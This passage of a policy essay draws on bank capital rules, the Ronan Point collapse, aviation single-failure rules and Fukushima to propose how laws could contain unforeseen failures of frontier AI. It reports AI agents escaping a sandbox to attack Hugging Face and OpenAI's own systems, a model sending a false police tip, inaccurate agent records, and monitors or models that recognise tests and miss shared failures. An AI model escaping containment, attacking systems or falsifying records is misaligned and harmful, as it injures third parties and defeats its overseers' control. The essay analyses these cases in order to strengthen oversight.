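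The EU AI Act already applies its extra duties to models that meet either of two conditions. The first is having capabilities that match the most advanced models, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. The second is designation by the Commission. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is less capable than the leading models and should be exempt.

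The right choice also depends on how heavy the duty is. An incident report is a small burden for a harmless company, so a law can cover anyone who meets any one sensible condition. A cap on research or a yearly audit is a much larger burden, which gives lawmakers a better reason to cover only developers who meet several conditions and accept that the law will miss some.

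## Simple limits against calibrated ones: evidence from bank regulation

Once lawmakers decide which developers a rule covers, they have to decide how much protection to require. They can set one crude limit for everyone, or base each model's requirement on an estimate of how dangerous it is. Bank regulators have used both approaches, and the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 tested them when many of the banks' risk estimates were wrong.

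### One bank, two ratios

A bank funds most of its lending with borrowed money, including its customers' deposits. The rest is capital, which belongs to the shareholders and takes the first losses. If a bank has $100 billion of assets and $2.5 billion of capital, its assets can lose 2.5% of their value before it owes more than it owns. Capital absorbs losses whether they come from fraud or a housing crash, so it protects a bank against failures nobody foresaw.

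The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets. The risk-weighted ratio first shrinks each asset according to how safe it is supposed to be. Basel I, the international agreement of 1988, sorted assets into four broad categories with fixed weights and required capital of at least 8% of the weighted total. Here is how the example bank might look:

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Weighted amount |
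|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | $50 billion | 0% | $0 |
| Mortgages | $45 billion | 50% | $22.5 billion |
| Loans to companies | $5 billion | 100% | $5 billion |
| Total | $100 billion | | $27.5 billion |

The bank's $2.5 billion of capital is 9.1% of the weighted total, so it passes. But its leverage ratio is 2.5%, below the 3% minimum that regulators adopted after the crisis. If its mortgages lost 6% of their value, the $2.7 billion loss would wipe out its capital.

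In 2004 a second agreement, Basel II, let banks estimate risk with their own models, subject to approval. A formula turned each estimate into a capital requirement, set so that losses should exceed it only once in a thousand years. According to *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021), the number of calculations for a large bank grew from single figures to hundreds of thousands or millions, and some banks' mortgage weights fell as low as 5%. At that weight, the example bank's weighted total drops to $7.25 billion and its risk-weighted ratio rises from 9.1% to 34%, although its loans and capital are unchanged. Its leverage ratio is still 2.5%.

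### Which measure picked out the failures

Aikman and colleagues compared 11 measures of a bank's health, using data from just before the crisis on 116 banks in 25 countries. Each bank had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. By the end of 2009, 42 had failed, which usually meant that a government had rescued them. For each measure, the researchers looked for the cut-off that best separated the failures from the survivors, giving equal weight to missed failures and false alarms.

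The best cut-off for the leverage ratio was 4.15%. Of the banks that failed, 74% were below it, compared with 35% of the survivors, a gap of 39 percentage points. The best cut-off for the risk-weighted ratio produced a gap of about 22 points. The typical failed bank had a risk-weighted ratio of 7.9%, close to the typical survivor's 8.3%, whereas their leverage ratios were further apart, at 3.5% and 4.7%.

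The Swiss bank UBS, which needed large-scale state support, had a leverage ratio of 1.7%. But the American bank Wachovia failed with a comfortable ratio of 5.6%, partly because it held so many subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit). The leverage ratio doesn't account for the kinds of assets a bank holds, so it could not have reflected that risk.

If the leverage ratio performed equally well across all 116 banks, it would flag about 31 banks that failed and 26 that survived. A regulator could reasonably use such a signal to demand more capital or inspect a bank more closely, but not to shut it down.

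There are also reasons to discount the result somewhat. The researchers chose the cut-offs knowing which banks had failed, which makes every measure look more accurate than it would have been in advance. The risk-weighted ratios used the old Basel I weights, so the comparison doesn't show how well the banks' own models would have predicted failure. And the leverage ratio was a weaker predictor among American banks, which already had to meet a leverage limit. Perhaps the limit had removed the most obvious weaknesses, or perhaps banks had learned to satisfy it while taking risks elsewhere. Either way, a measure that predicts failure well may become less predictive once it is a rule.

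### Why ignoring information can help

Aikman and colleagues tested the modelling approach directly in a simulation. They used records of bond defaults from 1920 to 2011 to generate 100 artificial histories, each 100,000 years long, and gave an imaginary bank a typical set of company loans. When the bank estimated risk from the previous five years, its losses exceeded its required capital ten times as often as the formula was meant to allow. With fixed weights, its losses never exceeded its required capital. The fixed weights required about 50% more capital, but they still did better after the researchers scaled them down to require the same amount on average.

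The modelled requirement failed because it used too few years of data. After a few calm years, the last crisis dropped out of the data, so the estimated risk and the required capital fell until defaults returned. The model needed about 20 years of data to perform as designed. It did beat the fixed weights on the riskiest loans, which default often enough to provide plenty of evidence, but it also required two to three times as much capital for them.

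Choosing between a simple rule and a detailed model involves a trade-off between bias and variance. A simple rule is biased because it leaves out things that matter. A detailed model is less biased but must estimate many quantities, and in a small sample those estimates partly reflect chance. Aikman and colleagues cite a study of investors dividing money among 25 assets, in which sophisticated methods beat an equal split only when they had more than 250 years of monthly data. Frontier AI has a record of only a few years, and developers keep replacing the models that produced it.

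Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, used such findings to argue against the whole direction of bank regulation. According to the Bank's summary of his speech, *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), he argued that complex rules are expensive to apply, rely on models fitted too closely to the past, and lead people to focus on satisfying the rules. Because complexity creates uncertainty, he said, "you do not fight complexity with complexity". He wanted the leverage ratio placed on an equal footing with the risk-weighted one. He also wanted more experienced supervisors to apply a shorter rulebook, so his proposal relied on human judgement as well as simple numbers.

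### Why regulators kept both

A leverage limit requires a bank to hold as much capital against a government bond as against a loan of the same size to a struggling company. A bank at the limit can therefore sell its bonds and make riskier loans that pay more interest, without needing extra capital. This was the main criticism of the leverage requirement when regulators introduced it. Smith (2020), in *The leverage ratio*, concluded from a working paper that banks do not seem to have taken excessive risks in this way. One likely reason is that the risk-weighted rule remained in force alongside the leverage limit.

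Basel III, the agreement that followed the crisis, requires banks to satisfy both rules, so that each compensates for errors in the other. The example bank needs $2.2 billion under the risk-weighted rule and $3 billion under the leverage rule, so the leverage rule determines how much it must hold. A bank with $50 billion of company loans and nothing else needs $4 billion under the risk-weighted rule and $1.5 billion under the leverage rule, so the risk-weighted rule determines the amount.

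A bank that fails either test has to act, and "or" arrangements like this usually produce more false alarms. Aikman and colleagues built a short decision tree from four simple measures. It correctly flagged 82% of the banks that failed, but it also wrongly flagged half of those that survived.

Combining rules means losing some simplicity. Martin Taylor, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, defended the committee's decision to reject the "glorious but spurious" simplicity of a flat leverage ratio, as reported in Central Banking's *BoE’s Taylor defends complexity of leverage ratio plans*. Risk-weighted requirements rise and fall over time, and he argued that the leverage ratio must move with them to remain a useful complement.

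Regulators later also added a floor, so a bank's own estimates can no longer reduce its weighted total below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. If the weights in the table were the standard ones, the example bank would have to count at least $19.9 billion, and its ratio would fall from 34% to 12.5%. The bank can still benefit from a better model, but only until its total reaches the floor, which applies even if nobody can find the error in the model.

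### Choosing a rule without knowing the odds

Minimax regret is one method decision theorists use to choose between rules when people cannot agree on probabilities. A rule's regret in a given future is how much worse it would turn out than the best available rule for that future. The method selects the rule whose largest regret across the possible futures is smallest.

Suppose a legislature is comparing three AI rules across three possible futures. The costs below are invented. They include compliance and harm and are in billions of dollars, with regret in brackets.

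| Rule | Models stay contained | Occasional breakouts | Severe new failure | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting only | 1 (0) | 20 (10) | 100 (65) | 65 |
| Reporting and fixed safeguards | 8 (7) | 10 (0) | 40 (5) | 7 |
| Cap on development | 30 (29) | 30 (20) | 35 (0) | 29 |

Minimax regret selects reporting with fixed safeguards, which is never more than $7 billion worse than the best choice. A legislature that cared only about the worst possible cost would choose the cap, which would cost at most $35 billion rather than $40 billion, but the cap would be expensive in the milder futures. Someone who was 90% sure that models would stay contained might reasonably prefer reporting alone. Minimax regret is useful when legislators can't agree on that probability.

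But the answer depends on which futures are on the list. Suppose nobody thought of a future in which the required safeguards all share a flaw, and agents exploit it at every laboratory on the same day. In that future, reporting alone costs $20 billion, fixed safeguards $90 billion and the cap $25 billion. Adding it to the list raises the largest regret from fixed safeguards to $70 billion, and the method then leads to the cap instead. Without it, the legislature would have applied the method correctly but chosen fixed safeguards, the wrong rule by its own standard.

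Robust decision making, the method Mengesha recommends for AI policy, covers far more possible futures and doesn't identify a single best policy. Analysts look for what a policy's failures have in common, revise the policy and test it again.

For the example bank, they might vary the losses on bonds, mortgages and company loans. With the $2.2 billion that the risk-weighted rule requires, the bank fails if mortgages alone lose more than 4.9%. With the $3 billion that the leverage rule requires, the threshold is 6.7%. Officials can then debate whether to protect the bank against losses above 6.7% without having to forecast the housing market, and they know to watch mortgage losses. Mengesha argues that people who disagree about how likely a disaster is can still compare what each of them would do if it approached.

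Every simulated failure comes from a quantity that someone chose to vary. Silicon Valley Bank reported healthy capital ratios at the end of 2022, including its leverage ratio. Rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds, but accounting rules let it leave most of those losses out of its capital. In March 2023 its customers withdrew $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed it the next. A model that varied only losses on loans would have missed the losses on safe bonds and the speed of the run.

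### A tax with a hard quota

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a different kind of ignorance, in which a regulator doesn't know what a firm knows. In the paper's mathematical model, a new technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the firm learns which as it develops the technology. The regulator can't even see how quickly the firm is learning. The firm is also willing to take more risk than society would want, for example because other people would bear some of the harm.

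The regulator can tax development in any pattern and wants the best result it can guarantee no matter how the firm learns. One solution is to charge a fixed entry fee, leave further development untaxed, and cap total development with a hard quota.

Leaving development untaxed below the quota keeps the firm responsive to bad news. Since the firm is keener to continue than the regulator, anything that persuades it to stop would also have persuaded the regulator. A tax that rose with each step could make the firm stop even if it had learned nothing bad.

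The quota protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism". Suppose a technology starts with a 70% chance of being safe, and if it is dangerous, each stage of development has a 50% chance of producing a visible warning. After one, two and three stages without a warning, the chance that it is safe rises to 82%, 90% and 95%. A firm that is satisfied with 65% would continue throughout, while a regulator who wants 99% would stop it at every stage. Yet a dangerous technology gets through three stages without a warning one time in eight. A tax that rises in proportion to development doesn't solve this, because a firm that becomes confident a little faster will pay it and continue, and in the worst cases society's losses have no upper limit.

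The quota's drawback is that it also stops a firm with good private evidence of safety, because the regulator cannot tell that firm from one that is only slightly more confident than before. In a later version, from November 2025, Koh and Sanguanmoo emphasise a quota that loosens or tightens as the regulator itself learns, which gives governments a reason to build their own expertise rather than rely on a developer's assurances. They doubt that planning for the worst case is usually a good guide to policy, but defend it here because the possible losses are so large. In their follow-up, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), firms also learn simply by waiting, and the best guarantee then comes from a cap on how fast a technology may grow.

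The regulator can set the quota without naming the harm in advance, which suits a rule meant for unforeseen failures. But the regulator still needs an initial estimate of how likely the technology is to be harmful, and of how much worse the harm gets as development proceeds. It also needs a way to measure development. Koh and Sanguanmoo's proof supports a hard limit on the right quantity but does not identify that quantity. They suggest training compute as one possible measure for AI, though a quota on compute becomes less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute.

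### Bank-style buffers for AI

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes safeguards for AI that increase with estimated risk, as capital does under the Basel rules. "Macro-prudential" regulation watches for dangers building up across a whole industry, not just inside one firm. The proposal covers models that laboratories use internally, and scores each one in three ways:

- **Effective compute-at-risk** multiplies training compute by two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously the model can act and one for how many people and systems it can reach.
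- **Cumulative red-team hours** count the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Hours count for less if the testers work for the developer or have limited access to the model.
- **The alignment robustness score** measures, from 0 to 1, how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

Mehta uses the example of a hypothetical model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Its autonomy is probably about 0.70 but could be 0.85, and its reach is probably about 0.15 but could be 0.25. Multiplying the operations by the most likely values gives 3.15 × 10^25, which is below the top tier's threshold of 5 × 10^25. But the proposal uses the highest plausible values, which give 6.4 × 10^25, so a developer that discloses little faces stricter controls. The testers logged 1,680 hours, which count as only 588 after weighting, below the minimum of 1,000. The robustness score is 0.62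 and should be at least 0.75. The developer would have to restrict the model's network access, stop it from writing to the company's software pipeline, freeze any expansion of its users and tools, and commission an independent evaluation.

The separate minimums are the best part of this design, because a low compute-at-risk score can't make up for poor testing. But the score has the same weakness as a risk weight. If the developer persuaded the regulator that the model's reach was at most 0.15, the cautious estimate would fall to 3.8 × 10^25 and the unchanged model would leave the top tier.

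The Hugging Face breach shows how serious this could be. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be in a sandbox, so their reach on paper was close to zero, and multiplying by a number that small gives even a very capable model a low score. Mehta anticipates the problem and sets a small minimum for reach. But with a minimum of, say, 0.02, a fully autonomous model of the same size would score only 6 × 10^24, about an eighth of the way to the top tier. The sandbox failed, but the score would have counted it as safe, much as Basel I counted government bonds as safe.

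Mehta expects developers to game the scores and borrows remedies from banking. These include standard tables for autonomy and reach that act as a floor, publication of both the company's own score and the standard one, and outside audits. Mehta would also tighten requirements across the industry when capabilities advance quickly. That would counteract the short memory that weakened the banks' models, provided officials can recognise rapid progress as it happens.

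### Does AI have anything like capital?

Capital works because it absorbs losses from any cause, comes in the same units as the losses, and is there before they occur. An auditor can also check it, if imperfectly, as Silicon Valley Bank showed. The candidates for AI have some of these properties:

| Candidate | Does it absorb harm from any cause? | Is it in the same units as the harm? | Can outsiders check it? |
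|---|---|---|---|
| Money set aside, or insurance | Only harm that money can repair | Yes, for financial losses | Yes |
| Hours of red-team testing | No, it makes some failures less likely | No | Partly |
| Robustness score | No | No | Partly, though a model may recognise the test |
| Time to intervene before harm becomes permanent | Only harm that develops slowly enough | Yes, for a failure that unfolds over time | Yes, through drills |

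The closest equivalent to bank capital for AI developers is money set aside to cover damage. Such a fund could have paid to rebuild Hugging Face's servers whether or not anyone had predicted the attack, and a developer with its own money at stake would have more reason to be careful. The fund could also compensate the families of people killed by an engineered disease, but it couldn't absorb those deaths the way capital absorbs a bad loan.

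A time limit is a more interesting candidate because it could prevent harm. A law might require developers to show that they can detect and stop a runaway agent within an hour, whatever the agent is doing. The attack on Hugging Face lasted many hours, so a one-hour limit would have helped if OpenAI had been watching the right systems. It would not help against a model that publishes dangerous instructions in a few seconds.

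Unlike capital, testing does nothing to reduce the damage from a flaw that goes unnoticed, though a thousand more hours of it might reveal the flaw. Mehta accepts that AI has no balance sheet to audit, no market that constantly reprices a laboratory's risk, and no equivalent of a central bank that can rescue the system after its buffers fail. Mehta also acknowledges that ratios and tiers could provide false assurance, and treats the scores as estimates to be tested in a pilot.

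A legislature can still borrow the floor that regulators put under the banks' models, since a floor does not require an equivalent of capital. A developer could use its own risk assessment to add or relax safeguards on a model, but never to go below a fixed minimum. If that minimum included monitoring agents' network traffic, OpenAI could have cited its sandbox to justify lighter controls on its hacking tests, but it would still have had to monitor the traffic.

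## Protection that works whatever the cause

A fixed minimum usually consists of named safeguards, which lawmakers choose with known dangers in mind. Regulators of buildings, aircraft and nuclear plants partly avoid this problem by making designers assume that something has failed, for whatever reason, and show that the damage would stay limited.

### Ronan Point

On the morning of 16 May 1968, a tenant on the 18th floor of Ronan Point, a new 22-storey block of flats in east London, lit a match to make tea. Gas had leaked from a faulty connection to her cooker, and it exploded, blowing out the walls at the corner of her flat. Nothing else supported the walls above, so the corners of the higher floors fell, and the weight of the debris brought down the corner of every floor below. The collapse killed four people and injured 17, one of whom later died, according to *Ronan Point Apartment Tower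 Collapse and its Effect on Building Codes* (2005).

The explosion was small enough to leave the tenant's hearing undamaged. UNC Charlotte's *The Ronan Point Apartment Tower Case* puts the pressure below 70 kilopascals, and the inquiry estimated that about 21 kilopascals was enough to move the outer wall. The inquiry concluded that a strong wind or a fire could have started a similar collapse, even though the design complied with the local by-laws. In November the housing minister, Anthony Greenwood, told Parliament that designers, professional bodies and government departments, "my own among them", had not appreciated the danger (Hansard, 1968).

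The building's structure was a deeper fault than the gas, because the loss of one wall could bring down a whole corner. In August the government advised councils to cut off the gas supply to blocks at risk, but the inquiry saw no reason to keep gas out of tall buildings once builders had strengthened them.

The rule that followed requires that, after an accident, a building must "not suffer collapse to an extent disproportionate to the cause", as quoted in New Steel Construction's *collapse rules progress to a higher level*. It doesn't mention gas. Under the government's guidance, *Approved Document A* (2013), designers of a block of flats with five to 15 storeys can either tie the parts of the structure together in a prescribed way or check on paper whether the building could withstand losing supports. For the second option, they remove one column, one beam that carries columns, or one length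 of load-bearing wall at a time, on every storey. Each time, the building must remain stable, and the floor area at risk of collapse on any storey must not exceed 15% of that storey or 100 square metres, whichever is smaller. The damage must also not spread beyond the adjacent storeys.

A support that fails this check becomes a "key element" and must withstand a load of 34 kilonewtons per square metre, about 1.6 times the pressure that would have moved Ronan Point's outer wall. Unlike the removal test, this load requirement depends on a guess about how violent an accident will be.

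The British guidance refers designers to a European standard, EN 1991-1-7, which separates accidents that designers can identify, such as a lorry hitting a column, from those they can't. The standard's Annex A covers local failure "from an unspecified cause". But for buildings above 15 storeys, which would include Ronan Point, the guidance calls for a risk assessment covering the hazards designers can reasonably foresee, together with any abnormal ones. It therefore relies most on foresight for tall blocks, even though Ronan Point showed how foresight can fail. Engineers can also run the removal test on these buildings.

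Kara (2021), in *How can a building just collapse?*, says the Ronan Point collapse led engineers throughout the world to give loads a second route to the ground. Such collapses are rare, so it is hard to measure how many the rule has prevented. Checking a design on paper also means assuming that the supports left after a failure are as strong as the drawings show. When workers dismantled Ronan Point in 1986, they found badly made joints throughout, some with less than half the specified mortar. In 2017, safety checks on the Ledbury Estate in south London showed that its tower blocks had never received the strengthening required after 1968.

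### No single failure

American rules for large passenger aircraft apply a similar idea to equipment. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised the main provision, 14 CFR 25.1309, effective September 2024. A failure is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Any catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", in practice about once in a billion flight hours, and "must not result from a single failure". The earlier wording, reproduced in LegalFix's *Equipment, systems, and installations*, set only a probability limit.

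The ban on single failures protects against mistakes in estimating how likely a failure is. A manufacturer might calculate that a valve will jam once in ten billion hours, but the calculation covers only the causes its engineers considered. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance that accompanies the rule, requires them to assume that any single component fails during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and the aircraft must survive that failure.

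The guidance also counts several failures as one if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent. For example, one fire might disable two hydraulic pumps in the same compartment, and two computers that rely on the same sensor might both act on the same wrong reading.

The rule's weak point is deciding which failures are catastrophic. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software that could push the aircraft's nose down relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing had not classed a false activation as catastrophic because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. False activations contributed to two crashes, one in 2018 and one in 2019, which killed 346 people.

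The single-failure ban has exceptions too. For example, it doesn't cover an engine that breaks apart and throws out fragments, because no practical design could guarantee survival wherever the fragments went. Separate rules reduce the chance of such a failure and the damage it does. Manufacturers can also disregard a failure if any experienced person would conclude that it would not happen. They can't argue this from probabilities, but the conclusion still depends on someone's judgement of what is possible.

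A backup may already have failed without anyone noticing. If a catastrophe requires two failures and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show that the hidden failures have a combined probability of at most one in 1,000, and that the remaining risk is low even if one has occurred. It must also show that adding further protection would be impractical.

Inspections are one way to meet such a limit. If a monitor breaks silently about once every 1,000 days and staff test it daily, each failure lasts half a day on average before they find it, so the monitor is broken about 0.05% of the time. With monthly tests, it is broken about 1.5% of the time. The same calculation applies to software that monitors AI agents, whatever caused the software to break.

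### Defence in depth and Fukushima

Nuclear regulators rely on defence in depth, several layers of protection arranged so that no single failure leads to disaster. *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, quotes the agency's description of "consecutive and independent levels of protection". There are normally five levels. Operators try to prevent faults, then to detect and control any that occur. Safety systems handle accidents that get past those two levels. If the reactor core is damaged anyway, operators try to limit the release of radiation, and emergency services protect people outside the plant.

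Engineers size the safety systems for the design basis, the set of accidents that a plant must be built to withstand. This makes the task manageable, since nobody can build a plant to withstand a flood of unlimited size. But the design basis is a list of expected failures, and several levels of protection may depend on that same list.

In March 2011 an earthquake cut the power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The operating reactors shut down, and emergency diesel generators powered the cooling that the fuel still needed. The plant's defences were designed for waves of up to 5.7 metres, but investigators estimated that the tsunami that followed the earthquake reached more than 14 metres, Security Magazine reports. The flood stopped 11 emergency generators and left one running, according to lecture slides from Tokai University (2025), and three reactor cores melted.

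The plant had a dozen backup generators, but one flood could reach nearly all of them. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International notes that much of the equipment performed remarkably well beyond its design basis, and that the tsunami defeated the single-failure rule by acting as an "overwhelming common cause".

At the time of the accident, the plant's defences were still based on the lower figure for tsunami height. TEPCO, which ran the plant, had received higher estimates but took no interim precautions, and the regulator did not press it to act, according to an account of the official findings posted by ICSF, an organisation that supports fishing communities.

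After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered plants to prepare for the loss of power, not just for bigger waves. The federal rule *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events* (10 CFR 50.155) requires each plant's plan to assume that all alternating-current power has gone and that the plant can no longer reach its normal source of cooling. Staff must still be able to cool the fuel, with help from outside the site for as long as they need it. The rule applies whichever extreme natural event caused the loss. It also lets plants choose their equipment, and they have mostly bought portable pumps and generators. The industry keeps more at two shared depots.

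Oddly, the rule requires plants to protect this backup equipment only against natural events as severe as those in the design basis. At Fukushima, that would have meant protection against a 5.7-metre wave. The tsunami could therefore have destroyed the emergency pumps along with everything else, leaving only the help from outside.

An earlier draft of the rule included requirements addressing newer estimates of flood and earthquake risk, but the commissioners removed them, according to the NRC's *MBDBE final rule Regulatory Analysis*. They also removed compulsory drills, although NRC guidance still covers drills as one way to comply. The commissioners approved the final rule by three votes to two in January 2019, Power Magazine reported in *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events*.

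### Layers that fail together

Suppose a system has three layers of protection, and each fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100). A shared cause can make them fail together far more often.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from one cause that disables all three. That cause occurs once in 1,000 times (1/10 × 1/100). Separate failures add less than one in a million to the chance that all three layers fail together. Each layer is as reliable as before, but the system is about a thousand times more likely to fail.

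| Design | How often every layer fails |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three layers, a tenth of failures shared | About 1 in 1,000 |
| The same, plus a fourth layer with the same shared cause | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Three layers, a hundredth of failures shared | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Three layers, a tenth of failures shared, plus an independent layer that fails once in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |

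Adding a fourth layer of the same kind barely improves safety, while adding one that works differently makes the system ten times safer, even if that layer is much less reliable. A regulator who counts safeguards, or checks each one separately, will miss this. In 1,000 trials, each layer would fail about ten times whether or not the failures were linked. To detect the link, someone has to test the layers together and record which failures coincide.

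When every layer of protection is designed around known dangers, an unforeseen danger is especially likely to get through them all. The psychologist James Reason compared layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes must line up for an accident to happen. *Learning from failure*, from Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers, points out that a path opens through all the layers if each one fails to account for the same risk.

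The IAEA advisers raise a related concern about small modular reactors, several of which may stand on one site and share a control room. If regulators set safety limits on the assumption that only one reactor fails, an event that disables several could exceed those limits. AI developers run far more copies of one model than there are reactors on a site. A limit on the harm one agent could do would have done little to limit the total harm in July, when about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

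### Removing a safeguard on paper

A law could require AI developers to adapt a method from British structural engineering by removing each safeguard in turn and showing that harm stays within a stated limit. They would not have to explain why a safeguard might fail. They could present the results in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

OpenAI's hacking tests would have failed this check. The company had already switched off its hacking filters, so without the sandbox, hundreds of skilled agents would have had a route to the internet. Monitoring remained, but people had to interpret its alerts. Nothing else in the design limited how many outside systems the agents could reach.

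Lawmakers would need a substitute for floor area, such as the number of actions agents could take before somebody stops them. If 1,000 agents can each contact ten outside machines a minute, and the developer needs 30 minutes to shut them down, the agents could make 300,000 contacts. A cap of 50 agents would reduce that to 15,000. The measure is crude, because one contact with a hospital could do more harm than thousands with ordinary websites, but a developer can calculate it without predicting what the agents will try to do.

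Developers could make the check easier to pass by describing one control as several. The aviation approach is a good answer to this. Safeguards that a developer can't show to be independent would count as one, and the developer would have to delete them together.

### Access, weights and recovery

Limiting an agent's access to what its task requires reduces the damage an unexpected action can do. A technical control that allowed only pre-approved actions would have blocked Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the Philadelphia police, even though nobody had thought to forbid it. Such controls also block many harmless actions, which makes agents less useful, so a law might reserve them for tests of dangerous abilities.

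Connections between agents also matter. Giving each of OpenAI's agents its own copy of the software installation service would have cost more but removed an easy way for them to cooperate.

**Security of model weights.** Nobody can recall a model's weights after a thief has published them, so nothing would limit the harm if the protection around them were removed. Weight security is therefore like a key element in a building and needs to be unusually strong.

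Limiting how fast data can leave a network protects against many kinds of theft. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the network allows only ten gigabytes an hour to leave, copying them out takes more than eight days, whether the thief is a foreign spy, an employee or the model itself. Anthropic announced limits of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They don't stop someone from carrying out a hard drive, and they help only if someone notices the traffic before the copying finishes.

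**Recovery with outside help.** American nuclear plants have to plan for help from beyond the site because an accident could disable everything on it. An AI developer could agree in advance with its cloud provider on how to cut off a runaway system, and store clean copies of important software with a company whose systems its agents can't reach. This would help after a cyberattack, an escape or an ordinary software fault, but not much with harm that spreads outside computers, such as a disease.

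Current laws cover these duties only in part:

| Duty | Current laws | Voluntary practice |
|---|---|---|
| Show that harm stays limited if a safeguard fails | No specific requirement | Some company policies promise to withhold a model that lacks required safeguards |
| Limit access and connections | State laws require a framework that addresses risks from internal use, including a model getting round oversight. The EU requires developers to assess and reduce risks. Neither sets particular limits | Developers use sandboxes and restrict what agents can do, to standards they choose |
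| Secure model weights | State laws require a framework that describes how the developer secures unreleased weights. The EU requires "adequate" cybersecurity | Controls on data leaving the systems that hold the weights, as at Anthropic |
| Agree recovery plans with outside parties | State frameworks must cover responses to critical safety incidents, but need not include agreements with outsiders | Some developers share information about threats through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum |

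The state laws mostly require a developer to describe its own approach and then follow it. This lets developers use good ideas that legislators did not have, but a modest plan also meets the requirement. The voluntary policies are firmer in places. Mengesha credits them with clear triggers and named decision-makers, but finds that they deal with each type of hazard separately. For example, a developer's protections become stricter when tests show a dangerous ability in biology. A failure that crosses categories, or belongs to none, may not trigger any stricter protections.

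### Safeguards with a shared origin

AI developers often use one model to monitor another. If both come from the same base model, they were trained on much of the same text, and the monitor may miss a harmful action that the other model misclassified as harmless. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach faced this problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts, some of them produced by other copies of the same model.

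A developer can measure part of the overlap between safeguards' failures. Suppose it gives two monitors the same 100,000 examples of forbidden behaviour, and each misses 1,000. If the misses were independent, both would miss about ten of the same examples, or one in 10,000. If both miss the same 200, they fail together 20 times as often as independence would imply. But the examples only cover behaviour that people have imagined, and a model may recognise a test, so a good result is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has seen.

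The obvious remedy is a monitor from another company. It may still have much in common with the first, since frontier developers use similar data and methods and sometimes train one model on another's outputs. It may also be less capable than the developer's own model. The arithmetic above suggests it could still be worth having, provided it fails in different places.

Simple controls share fewer causes of failure with an AI model than a second model does. A limit on network traffic, for example, doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of whether the traffic looks suspicious. Human reviewers also make the safeguards more varied, but they often see only what the software shows them. At Fukushima, the loss of instruments left operators with little idea of the reactors' condition, according to *IAEA Fukushima Report*, a summary by the pro-nuclear campaign group SONE. Reviewers of AI agents would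 be in a similar position if the agents' records were wrong, as some were in July.

A mistaken belief can also cause several safeguards to fail together. OpenAI felt able to switch off its filters because it trusted the sandbox. When developers relax one safeguard because they trust another, the two are no longer independent, even if they use different technology. A law could require developers to record each such decision and rerun the removal test with the relaxed safeguard counted as missing.

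### A registry of response plans

Even well-separated safeguards sometimes fail, and the response may involve several companies and government agencies that have never discussed it. Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry" to make them discuss it beforehand. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for them. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and point out gaps and conflicts. The scenarios could be widely available, but the plans might remain confidential because they could reveal weaknesses.

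Comparing the developers' plans is the most valuable part because it can reveal common-cause failures in the response itself. For example, three developers might each have a sensible plan that relies on the same cloud provider's emergency team, which couldn't help all of them at once. No developer could find this problem by checking only its own plan, however carefully.

The registry might also have helped last July, when OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face announced it. By then the agents had also begun attacking OpenAI's research systems. If every developer had filed a plan for searching its own records within a day of such an announcement, OpenAI might have found the agents before that second attack, though this would not have prevented the first.

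Mengesha bases the case for the registry partly on climate change experiments in which players paid into a common fund to avoid a disaster. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know how much they needed to pay, even among those who wanted it to succeed. Mengesha argues that AI companies are in a similar position because they can't see what the others would do. The comparison is suggestive, but a registry would remove only some of the uncertainty, because companies would learn one another's plans but not where the danger lies.

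A more basic difficulty is that a library of scenarios is another list, so it can leave out unforeseen failures. Mengesha acknowledges that it could be too narrow to include new risks or too broad to prepare for. Writing scenarios about what has been lost, an approach drawn from the nuclear rule, would reduce this problem. "A model's weights are public", "a developer can no longer trust its own records" and "a major cloud provider must shut down within an hour" could each follow from dozens of causes, including some that nobody has thought of. A plan for any of them would be useful whatever the cause.

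Mengesha suggests that good plans could earn a company lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and that a company might forfeit a bond if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. The bond would give companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to set triggers so high or so vague that they never clearly apply. The authority would have to reject such plans, which would require staff who understand the technology and a panel that companies can't control.

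Companies might also file impressive plans they could not carry out. Mengesha's minimum version of the registry therefore includes regular tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a scenario. Unannounced drills would be a stronger test. An official could call a developer at night, say that one of its safeguards had failed, and time how long it took to find someone with the authority to shut down the affected agents.

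## General duties and safety cases

A drill tests only the scenario an official chooses. A law can depend less on such choices if it gives companies a general duty to keep danger acceptably low, by whatever means work, and to prove that they have done so. If the law only lists required measures, an official who wants to intervene has to show that the company broke a rule. When the company has the burden of proof, it must also address hazards that no rule mentions.

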